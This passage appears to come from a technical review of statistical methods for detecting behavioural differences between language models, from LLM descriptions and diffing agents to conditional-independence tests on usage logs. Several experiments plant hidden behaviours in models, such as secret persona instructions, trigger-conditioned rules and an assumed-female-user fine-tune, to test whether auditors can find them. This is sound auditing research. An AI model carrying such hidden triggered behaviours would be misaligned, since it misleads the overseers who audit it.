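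The method first groups the prompts into contexts, either by clustering their embeddings or by using a dataset's own categories, and sends each prompt to both models. It then splits each context into two halves, so that no prompt appears in both. GPT-5 reads about 20 responses by each model from the first half and describes how the two models' responses differ. A second language model then reads this description and one prompt and response from the other half, without being told which model wrote the response. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the description of one of the two models, P.

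If the description is useful, responses from P should score higher than those from Q. Pope and colleagues check this with a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the two sets of scores, and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to all descriptions for a dataset at q = 0.05. They also report the AUC, here the probability that a random response from P outscores one from Q. For N scores, half from each model, a description passes at level α if its AUC is at least about

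0.5 + z/√(3N)

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. With 135 descriptions, the strictest cut-off is α = 0.05/135 = 0.00037, which requires an AUC of 0.68 if N = 120. In one comparison, however, 108 descriptions passed, so the last of them only had to meet α = 0.04. That corresponds to an AUC of 0.59, close to the lowest value among the descriptions that passed.

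To test the procedure, Pope and colleagues gave one copy of a Gemini model a hidden instruction to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a utilitarian or someone interested in music. For each of 36 personas, they searched for differences using prompts about the other 35. In every run, at least one description identified the persona, and on average 65% of contexts produced such a description. The rate varied from 88% for a desire to influence the world to 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, a view that the model rarely expressed even when told to. A language model judged whether the descriptions matched the personas, and it agreed with two human raters about as often as they agreed with each other.

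They then studied three changes to open models. Reasoning distillation trained Llama-3.1 8B on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Knowledge editing rewrote the weights of Llama-3 8B to change ten facts. Unlearning fine-tuned Llama-2 7B to remove its knowledge of Harry Potter. The prompts came from Persona (statements about personality and values), BOLD (openings of Wikipedia sentences) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The table gives the number of descriptions that passed, averaged over three runs.

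| Change | Persona, of 135 | BOLD, of 50 | TruthfulQA, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

The distilled model stayed closer to the question, as expected, but it also rejected harm more consistently and more often described itself as an AI without goals of its own. The edited model often brought up Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union. One of its ten edits had set an eighteenth-century theatre director's place of death to Tirana, the capital of Albania, and Pope and colleagues suspect that such edits affected responses on unrelated topics. A conventional benchmark that uses only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" showed almost no change in the edited model.

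After unlearning, the model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or assigned people the wrong occupation. These problems were mild and appeared almost only on BOLD. A developer who tested only the Persona prompts would have found no side effects.

A description that passes helps tell the models apart, but parts of it may still be wrong, because many descriptions combine several traits and the test does not check each one separately. The number that pass also depends on the scoring model. For knowledge editing, it averaged 29 per dataset with Qwen as the scorer, 14 with Gemini and 17 with GPT-5-nano. Pope and colleagues interpret the lack of findings for unlearning on Persona as a sign that the procedure does not produce false differences. Comparing a model with itself would be a better check, since the unlearned model does differ from the original.

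### Fixed prompts

The choice of prompts matters as much for other ways of writing descriptions. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods on the same 1,000 WildChat prompts. In the first, a language model lists the differences between the two responses to each prompt, software clusters these differences, and the language model summarizes each cluster. The second runs all the responses through a third model and uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks that model's internal activations into many features, ideally with one recognisable meaning each. It then looks for features that are active more often for one model's responses than for the other's. Neither method needs access to the internals of the models being compared.

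On 500 other prompts, a language model judged whether each description applied and, if so, to which model's response. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the description applies, and accuracy is the share of those on which it applies to the right model's response. The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency. The language-model method described behaviour more broadly ("uses tables"), while the autoencoder often picked out individual characters, such as the vertical bars in a table.

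Both methods found that a version of Qwen-2.5-7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. The language-model method's description had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). If the models didn't differ in this way, a judge who didn't know which was which would pick the right one on all 17 prompts with probability 1/131,072, so this is strong evidence of a rare difference. Only the language-model method found that the fine-tuned model's responses were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

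The methods also found undocumented differences between two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Kempf and colleagues confirmed by direct counting that the share of responses with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. They did not run either method on two copies of one model, so their study gives no false-positive rate.

Neither method found that one Gemma model had been trained to assume its user is a woman. The model shows this behaviour when someone asks what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were likely to elicit it. Kempf and colleagues collected 200 more responses to each of these 57 prompts from both the trained and the original model. Each model assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them. Describing the responses better would not have helped, because the difference barely appeared in them.

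### Agents that search for revealing prompts

An interpretability team at Google DeepMind lets a language model choose the prompts. This "diffing agent" starts from a seed prompt and can send further prompts to both models over at most ten turns, getting up to five responses per model to each prompt. It sees only the responses. It must then report one difference, including the circumstances in which it occurs, or state that it found none. The team runs the agent 50 times, each with a different seed prompt.

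Agents can find narrow differences that a fixed set of prompts might miss. For example, when asked for a short story about a "brave" member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always wrote about a man and often named him Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the character's name and gender. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helpline numbers when it refused to explain how to build weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro added them only if the request mentioned self-harm.

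Google DeepMind found that the agents seldom reported a difference when the two models were identical. The team also planted rules in one of two otherwise identical models, such as replying in French to prompts of under 30 words. The software added the hidden instruction only when a prompt met the rule's condition, to avoid changing the model's responses to other prompts. Each finding earned up to half a point for identifying the condition and up to half a point for identifying the behaviour.

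For the French rule, one agent reported a switch at about 175 characters, which earned full marks. But agents were generally better at identifying the behaviour than the condition that triggered it. In one test, a model changed how it indented Python code only if the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent noticed the change in indentation but missed its connection to animals. The condition matters here because it determines which prompts the models answer differently. Google DeepMind cautions that the result may depend on its choice of rules. In another test with subtle changes, agents that could compare two models almost always did better than agents that saw only the altered one.

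The agents also missed the Gemma model's assumption about its user, although they could have asked about weddings. They reported shorter responses and less formatting, which spot checks supported. An agent may therefore settle on an obvious side effect and never try the prompts that reveal the intended change. A fixed set of prompts also lets us estimate how often a difference occurs under a known π, which we can't do with prompts chosen by an agent.

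### Why search results need fresh responses

A search over many prompts can produce seemingly convincing evidence that two identical models differ. Suppose two copies of a model answer yes half the time, and an agent asks each copy a question five times. The probability that one copy says yes every time and the other says no every time is 1/512. A permutation test on those ten answers gives p = 2/252, or 0.008. If the agent tries 500 such questions, the probability of at least one complete split is 62%. The p-value would be valid for a question chosen in advance, but not for one selected from the 500 because its answers differed most.

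Telling agents to be sceptical does not prevent false findings. Google DeepMind tells its agents to presume that the models are identical and to require evidence at the 5% level, but each agent decides what to test and when to stop, which can raise its false-positive rate above 5%. Even if every run kept the rate at 5%, 50 runs on identical models would yield two or three false findings on average. The team expects that having a separate agent validate findings would substantially reduce these errors.

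Fresh responses to the selected prompt remove the selection effect, because the tester chose the prompt without seeing them. They also give an unbiased estimate of the size of the difference, whereas the estimate from the original responses is too large. To confirm a general rule, the tester needs new prompts as well. For the French rule, these could be short and long prompts on many topics, sent to both models in equal numbers. The tester should fix the prompts, the grading and the number of responses beforehand, and should include every rule that reaches this stage, successful or not, in the Benjamini–Hochberg calculation.

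One version of the test by Massiani and colleagues lets the tester choose each new prompt after seeing earlier responses and check the results at any time. In principle, the tester could use it to search for prompts on which the models differ without collecting a separate confirmation sample. But the test's guarantee requires a correct value of S, and the bootstrap that replaces S in practice lacks that guarantee.

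## Comparing models from logs with different prompts

Auditors often have only usage logs, in which users chose which model to send each prompt to. In the refusal example, 10% of the prompts in one log and 40% in the other were risky, and this alone made two identical models look different. The auditor has to separate differences between the models from differences between the prompt distributions π_P and π_Q, which are usually unknown.

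### Why the logs are not enough

If no prompt appears in both logs, a single model could have produced both by answering each prompt as the log shows, however different the responses look. To rule this out, the auditor has to assume something about how responses vary between similar prompts or about how the prompts reached the models.

Lee and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect for prompts and responses that are continuous numerical vectors. If a test rejects with probability at most α for every pair of distributions that satisfies H₀, then its power is at most α against every pair that violates H₀, whatever the sample size. The proof builds on a 2020 result by Shah and Peters about tests of conditional independence. That result assumes random labels, so Lee and colleagues extended it to logs of fixed size.

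For intuition, suppose each prompt is a number between 0 and 1, and two models, P and Q, differ. We alter the prompts slightly, so that nearly all of P's have an even digit in the 1,000th decimal place and nearly all of Q's have an odd one. If one new model answers all the prompts, imitating P when that digit is even and Q when it is odd, then H₀ is true because the same model wrote both logs. Yet the logs look almost the same as before. No test can be sensitive to every distant digit, so for any given test there is a decimal place far enough out that the test rejects the altered logs about as often as the original ones. A valid test rejects the altered logs at most a share α of the time, so it rejects the original logs at most about that often.

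The theorem does not strictly apply to text, because text is discrete. But long prompts rarely recur, and most methods replace them with embedding vectors, so auditors face much the same difficulty in practice.

The argument depends on H₀ allowing any two prompt distributions. If the design guarantees that π_P = π_Q, the construction fails because it gives the two models different prompt distributions. The whole-pair shuffle is then valid and can have power. Repeated discrete prompts also avoid the problem. If "Is 97 prime?" appears fifty times in each log, no hidden digit distinguishes P's copies from Q's, and a within-prompt shuffle compares the answers directly. So an auditor should look first for prompts that occur in both logs, such as popular questions and automated queries.

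### When the routing probabilities are known

Sometimes a gateway assigns requests to models at random, with probabilities that depend on the prompt and that the operator has recorded. The propensity e(x) is the probability that a record with prompt x comes from P. If a share ρ of all records comes from P, then

e(x) = ρπ_P(x) / (ρπ_P(x) + (1 − ρ)π_Q(x))

In the refusal example, suppose the logs are the same size and P's log is the one with 10% risky prompts. Then e is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2 for risky prompts and 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6 for ordinary ones.

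Moskvichev and colleagues use known propensities to replace the whole-pair shuffle. With t_i = 1 for a record labelled P and 0 for one labelled Q, the tester draws new labels with probability proportional to

Π_i e(x_i)^(t_i) · (1 − e(x_i))^(1 − t_i)

and keeps the number of records from each model fixed. Take one risky and one ordinary record, one from each model. Giving the ordinary record to P has weight 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and giving it the risky one has weight 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The shuffle therefore chooses the first arrangement six times out of seven, whereas an ordinary shuffle would choose it half the time.

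If e is correct and lies strictly between 0 and 1, the false-positive rate is at most α at any sample size and for any of the CMMD statistics. Most auditors of usage logs have to estimate e, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

### Testing for conditional independence

Because H₀ is a statement of conditional independence, an auditor can use one of the many existing conditional-independence tests. But these tests assume random labels, and a cut-off derived for random labels can be badly wrong for two logs, whose label counts are fixed. Suppose half the labels are P, the prompt carries no information about the label, and a test adds up Y_i(t_i − ½). If every Y_i is 1, this sum has variance n/4 when labels are random, but is exactly zero when the counts are fixed.

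For logs of sizes n_P and n_Q, the binomial draw of Lee and colleagues works as follows:

1. Choose a small ε and set c = 3 log(1/ε) / (2 min(n_P, n_Q)).
2. Let ñ be (1 + c − √(c² + 2c)) · (n_P + n_Q), rounded down.
3. Draw the number of P records from a binomial distribution with ñ trials and success probability n_P/(n_P + n_Q). The remaining trials give the number of Q records.
4. If either log has too few records, do not reject H₀. Otherwise take the required numbers, mix them and run the conditional-independence test.

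The selected records now behave like independent draws with random labels. ε limits the probability that the draw requires more records than a log contains. With 1,000 records per log and ε = 0.05, the method keeps 1,819 of the 2,000 records. The share it discards shrinks as the logs grow, and the converted test keeps the large-sample validity and power of the original. It also relies on the original test's assumptions, under which the impossibility theorem does not apply.

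The generalised covariance measure, due to Shah and Peters, is a simple example of such a test. Let s_i be a numerical score for a response and f(x) the average score for prompt x over both models. For each record, the tester computes

R_i = (s_i − f(x_i)) · (t_i − e(x_i))

and divides the average of R_i by its standard error. The first factor is what the prompt fails to predict about the score, and the second is what it fails to predict about the label. If H₀ holds and f and e are accurate, the two are uncorrelated. In general, R_i has expectation

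E[e(X)(1 − e(X))(m_P(X) − m_Q(X))]

where m_P(x) and m_Q(x) are the models' average scores on prompt x. Opposite differences on separate prompts can therefore cancel, as they do for the two prime questions. Other conditional-independence tests detect more kinds of difference, but have to learn more from the data.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence*, propose a test that needs an estimate of only one function. For comparing models, that function is e(x). The tester computes the residual r_i = t_i − ê(x_i) for each record, links each response to its nearest neighbours among the other responses, and calculates

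T = −Σ r_i r_j / √(Σ r_i² r_j²)

where both sums run over linked pairs. If similar responses come from the same model more often than the prompts predict, the products are mostly positive and T is negative. Under H₀, T is approximately standard normal in large samples if the estimate ê is accurate enough. The distance between records should take the prompts into account as well as the responses. Otherwise a yes to "Is 97 prime?" is as close to a yes to "Is 91 prime?" as to another yes to the same question, and the products cancel.

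In four simulated settings where the null hypothesis was true, Liu and colleagues ran each test 500 times at the 5% level. Their test rejected the null in 4.4–6.8% of runs when it used a single data split, and in 5.4–7.8% when it also swapped the roles of the two halves. One existing test, which combines many data splits with a term meant to increase power, rejected it in 95.6% of runs in one setting with 500 observations and in 88.2% with 1,000.

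These simulations adjusted for 20 variables, but a model comparison must adjust for the whole prompt, which is much harder to summarise. The study's applications to language models test whether the content of a response helps to predict a human rating, an error label or an automated judge's preference beyond features such as length, and do not directly compare two models.

### Reweighting one log to match the other

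Another approach is to make one log's prompt mix look like the other's. The density ratio

r(x) = π_P(x) / π_Q(x)

measures how much more common prompt x is in P's log than in Q's. If the models are equal, weighting Q's records by r gives the joint distribution of P's records:

π_P(x)P(y|x) = r(x) · π_Q(x)Q(y|x)

In the refusal example, r is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25 for risky prompts and 0.90/0.60 = 1.5 for ordinary ones. Of 200 records in Q's log, the auditor expects 80 risky prompts with 64 refusals and 120 ordinary prompts with 6 refusals. The weighted number of refusals is 64 × 0.25 + 6 × 1.5 = 25, the same as in P's log. When P became stricter, the pooled refusal rates of 18% for P and 35% for Q wrongly made Q look stricter. Weighting lowers Q's rate to 12.5%, so P correctly appears stricter.

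Weighting reduces precision because a few heavily weighted records can dominate the estimate. A standard approximation for the effective number of records is (Σr)²/Σr², which is 145 here instead of 200.

An auditor can estimate r with a classifier that reads only the prompt and predicts which log it came from. If the logs have equal size, r(x) = e(x)/(1 − e(x)). For risky prompts this gives 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, as before.

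Lee and colleagues use the weights in two kinds of test. For the MMD, let V and V′ be independent prompt–response pairs from P's log and W and W′ independent pairs from Q's, with prompts X_W and X_W′. The weighted squared distance is

E[k(V, V′)] + E[r(X_W) r(X_W′) k(W, W′)] − 2E[r(X_W) k(V, W)]

Their other test trains a classifier h to guess the model from the prompt and the response together. Its weighted accuracy is

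½ Pr(h(V) = P) + ½ E[r(X_W) · 1{h(W) = Q}]

The weighted accuracy equals ½ for every classifier if the models are equal. Suppose h guesses Q for a refusal and P for any other response. In the original refusal example, its unweighted accuracy is (0.875 + 0.35)/2 = 61%, which looks like evidence of a difference, but its weighted accuracy is (0.875 + 0.125)/2 = 50%.

The auditor should estimate r on different records from those used for the test, because reusing the same records introduces bias. Lee and colleagues use 80% of the records to estimate the ratio r and 20% for the test, then rotate the parts so that every record contributes to the test statistic.

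### A conformal rank test

Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, also use density ratios, but they compare ranks. Conformal prediction is a way of judging whether a new observation fits a sample by its rank among the sample's scores. The test works as follows:

1. Use part of both logs to estimate g(x) = π_Q(x)/π_P(x) and the score v(x, y) = P(y|x)/Q(y|x).
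2. From the remaining data, take K records from Q and give each one its own batch of m records from P.
3. Weight each of the m + 1 records in a group by its value of g, divided by the group's total.
4. Let U be the total weight of the records that score below the Q record, plus a random fraction of the weight of those that tie with it, including its own.
5. Average the K values of U and compute T = √(12K) · (½ − Ū).

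If the models are equal and g is correct, each U is uniform between 0 and 1, with variance 1/12, so T is approximately standard normal. If the models differ and v is accurate, Q's records tend to get low scores and T is large. At α = 0.05, the test rejects when T is at least 1.645. In the refusal example, g is 4 for risky prompts and ⅔ for ordinary ones, so a risky record counts six times as much as an ordinary one.

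A bad estimate of v only reduces the test's power, but a bad estimate of g can cause false positives. Hu and Lei show this in a simulation with five numerical covariates and a true null hypothesis. The table gives rejection rates for m = 50 over 1,000 runs.

| Records from Q | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest | Random forest for v, true g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.4% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
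| 500 | 6.5% | 6.0% | 41.7% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 4.9% | 6.1% | 69.0% | 4.7% |
| 5,000 | 5.7% | 5.6% | 100% | 5.6% |

With the random forest, more data made the result worse. The average error in its weights fell from 0.67 to 0.49, but the number of ranks K grew from 38 to 588, which made the test precise enough to detect the remaining error. An auditor with millions of log records could therefore get a very small p-value for two identical models. If the prompt distributions are equal by design, every weight is 1/(m + 1), so no ratio has to be estimated.

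### How the methods compare

Lee and colleagues compared twelve tests on simulated data with ten numerical covariates. In one scenario, the average response differed by 0.5 between the groups. They drew the covariates either from two normal distributions, whose density ratio is unbounded, or from the same distributions cut off at ±0.5, which bounds the ratio. The table shows rejection rates for five of the tests at the largest sample size, 2,000, over 500 runs.

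| Test | False positives, unbounded | Power, unbounded | False positives, bounded | Power, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted MMD, all pairs | 7.0% | 9.4% | 6.2% | 100% |
| Weighted classifier | 2.4% | 8.8% | 6.4% | 99.0% |
| Hu and Lei's rank test | 3.0% | 68.8% | 6.2% | 99.6% |
| Generalised covariance measure | 4.4% | 70.2% | 6.0% | 93.0% |
| MMD with kernel smoothing | 5.6% | 49.0% | 8.2% | 100% |

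Uneven weights may explain why the weighted MMD and the weighted classifier barely worked in the unbounded setting. Four covariates there each differ in mean by one standard deviation, which makes E[r²] equal to e⁴, or about 55. Even with the exact ratio, 1,000 records count for about as much as 18 equally weighted ones. With the bounded covariates, 1,000 records count for about as much as 730 equally weighted ones.

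No test was best in every scenario. The generalised covariance measure lost power when the responses differed mainly in their spread. In that case, the weighted MMD and classifier tests did better than Hu and Lei's test, which also has to estimate how the responses differ. Some tests had problems with small samples. For example, with bounded covariates and a sample size of 200, the weighted classifier test rejected a true null hypothesis in 21.6% of runs.

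High-dimensional covariates, such as prompt embeddings, may also lead to too many false positives. Lee and colleagues drew two groups from a dataset of superconducting materials with 81 features. When they estimated the ratio with linear logistic regression, several tests, especially those based on classifiers, rejected true null hypotheses too often. A more flexible kernel version improved the false-positive rates considerably. Hu and Lei kept the false-positive rate near 5% with 500 covariates, but only five of them mattered, which suited their sparse linear classifier. None of these experiments used prompts or language models.

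### Combining a response model with a propensity model

The density-ratio tests rely on a model of which log a prompt came from, while kernel ridge regression relies on a model of how responses depend on prompts. Moskvichev and colleagues combine the two in a doubly robust estimator, so that each can correct errors in the other.

Let φ(y) be the features of a response, and let μ̂_P(x) and μ̂_Q(x) be the response models' predictions of its average features under P and Q. For P, the corrected value for record i is

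μ̂_P(x_i) + (t_i / ê(x_i)) · (φ(y_i) − μ̂_P(x_i))

If the record comes from P, the second term adds the prediction error, scaled up to account for similar prompts that went to Q. If it comes from Q, the prediction is unchanged. The corrected value for Q uses μ̂_Q and replaces t_i and ê(x_i) with 1 − t_i and 1 − ê(x_i).

On risky prompts, P's true refusal rate is 80% and the true propensity is 0.2. A bad response model might ignore the prompt and always predict the pooled rate of 12.5%, and a bad propensity model might always predict 0.5.

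| Predicted refusal rate | Estimated propensity | Average corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (right) | 0.5 (wrong) | 80% |
| 12.5% (wrong) | 0.2 (right) | 80% |
| 12.5% (wrong) | 0.5 (wrong) | 39.5% |

The average error is (μ̂_P − μ_P)(1 − e/ê), which is zero if either μ̂_P or ê is right. When both are slightly wrong, the error is a product of two small numbers.

For every record, the estimator subtracts Q's corrected value from P's, then uses kernel ridge regression to predict this difference from the prompt. The average squared length of the predictions estimates the squared CMMD at level 1, and the other levels are estimated similarly. The estimate converges to the true value if the product of the two models' errors shrinks faster than the regularisation parameter λ. This condition is somewhat stricter than the usual doubly robust one, which requires only one model to be consistent,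 though λ typically shrinks slowly.

Fitting the difference directly also helps when two models have complicated but similar responses. In a simulation by Moskvichev and colleagues, the average responses were cos(4πx) + 0.5x² and cos(4πx). Their quadratic kernel could not fit the cosine, but it could fit the difference, 0.5x². The doubly robust estimate was closer to the true distance than the standard one, and its power rose towards 100% much faster, although both did poorly at level 0. But they gave the estimator and the test the true propensity, so the simulation does not show how well the method works when an auditor has to estimate it.

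### Prompts that only one model received

All these corrections require overlap, which means that both models could have received each prompt in the comparison (0 < e(x) < 1). If one service receives only coding questions and the other only requests for fiction, no method can compare the models on either topic. A regression will still produce an estimate by extrapolating, but the estimate depends on the regression's assumptions about prompts that one of the models never received.

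Weak overlap causes a similar problem. Suppose legal questions make up 10% of P's log and 0.1% of Q's, a density ratio of 100. If Q's log has 1,000 records, about one is a legal question, and its response carries a tenth of the total weight. Capping the weights makes the estimate more stable but leaves part of the prompt-mix difference uncorrected. The auditor can instead drop prompts whose estimated propensity is close to 0 or 1 and report what share of each log remains. The conclusion then applies only to the remaining prompts.

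Hu and Lei suggest checking the density ratio by measuring how often the classifier assigns a record to the wrong group, but limited overlap also makes this check harder to interpret. They split 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise by air velocity, swapped a small share of records between the two groups, and hid the velocity from the test. The median p-value over 1,000 random splits was at most 0.003 with logistic regression and between 0.29 and 0.50 with a neural network. Hu and Lei trust the neural network more because it misclassified only 8–17% of records, compared with 20–74% for logistic regression. But so few errors are also a sign that the groups have few comparable records, which may partly explain the large p-values.

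### Context missing from the log

A log may contain the user's latest message but not the earlier conversation, the system prompt or an attached file. Such unrecorded context is a confounder if it affects the response and differs between the logs. Writing u for the context and M for a single model behind both logs, the recorded response distribution in log Z is

Σ_u Pr(u | x, Z) · M(y | x, u)

which can differ between logs because of its first factor, even though M is the same.

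Suppose the message is "How do I kill it?" The model refuses 2% of the time when the conversation was about a frozen computer program and 80% of the time when it was about a neighbour's dog. If 90% of these conversations are about computers in one log and 50% in the other, the refusal rates for the identical message are 9.8% and 41%. Density ratios cannot correct this, because the recorded prompt is the same in both logs. A test that shuffles responses within each prompt would also reject too often, because the responses are not exchangeable between the logs.

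Adding the conversation history to X removes this source of bias but weakens overlap, because long conversations almost never repeat. The history also contains the model's own earlier responses, so conditioning on it compares only the models' next responses. Restricting the comparison to opening messages avoids both problems, but it ignores later turns and doesn't remove differences in system prompts or stored user preferences.

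An embedding can lose context that the log contains. Simnacher, Keilbar and colleagues (2026) show in *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text* that any information lost in embedding the conditioning text acts like an omitted variable and can inflate false positives. They call an embedding sufficient if it keeps the text's information about either the label or the embedded response. A poor embedding of the response mainly reduces the test's power.

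For example, suppose two identical models say yes to "Is 97 prime?" with probability 0.9 and to "Is 91 prime?" with probability 0.1. One log contains the two questions in the ratio 70:30 and the other in the ratio 30:70. If the embedding treats the questions as the same prompt, one model appears to say yes 66% of the time and the other 34%.

In simulations based on real pairs of speeches and summaries, Simnacher and colleagues found that tests with a sufficient embedding kept the false-positive rate at its nominal level when the label was categorical. With insufficient embeddings, the amount by which the rate exceeded that level ranged from negligible to large, and in the worst cases it grew steeply with the sample size.

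They then applied the tests to summaries of German parliamentary speeches by two language models. The speech was the prompt, the summary was the response, and the label was the speaker's party group or gender, so they tested each model for bias rather than comparing the two models. For every combination of embeddings they tried, the summaries contained information about the speaker's party group and gender beyond what was in the speech. The researchers think memorisation is a plausible cause, since the models may have seen the speeches, or others by the same speakers, during training.

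An auditor can check whether information about the prompts has been lost by splitting one model's log into two groups by a feature of the raw prompts, such as their length or whether they contain code. The split should be partly random so that the groups overlap. The same model wrote the responses in both groups, so if a test rejects much more often than α over many such splits, the embedding or the estimated propensity has failed to account for that feature.
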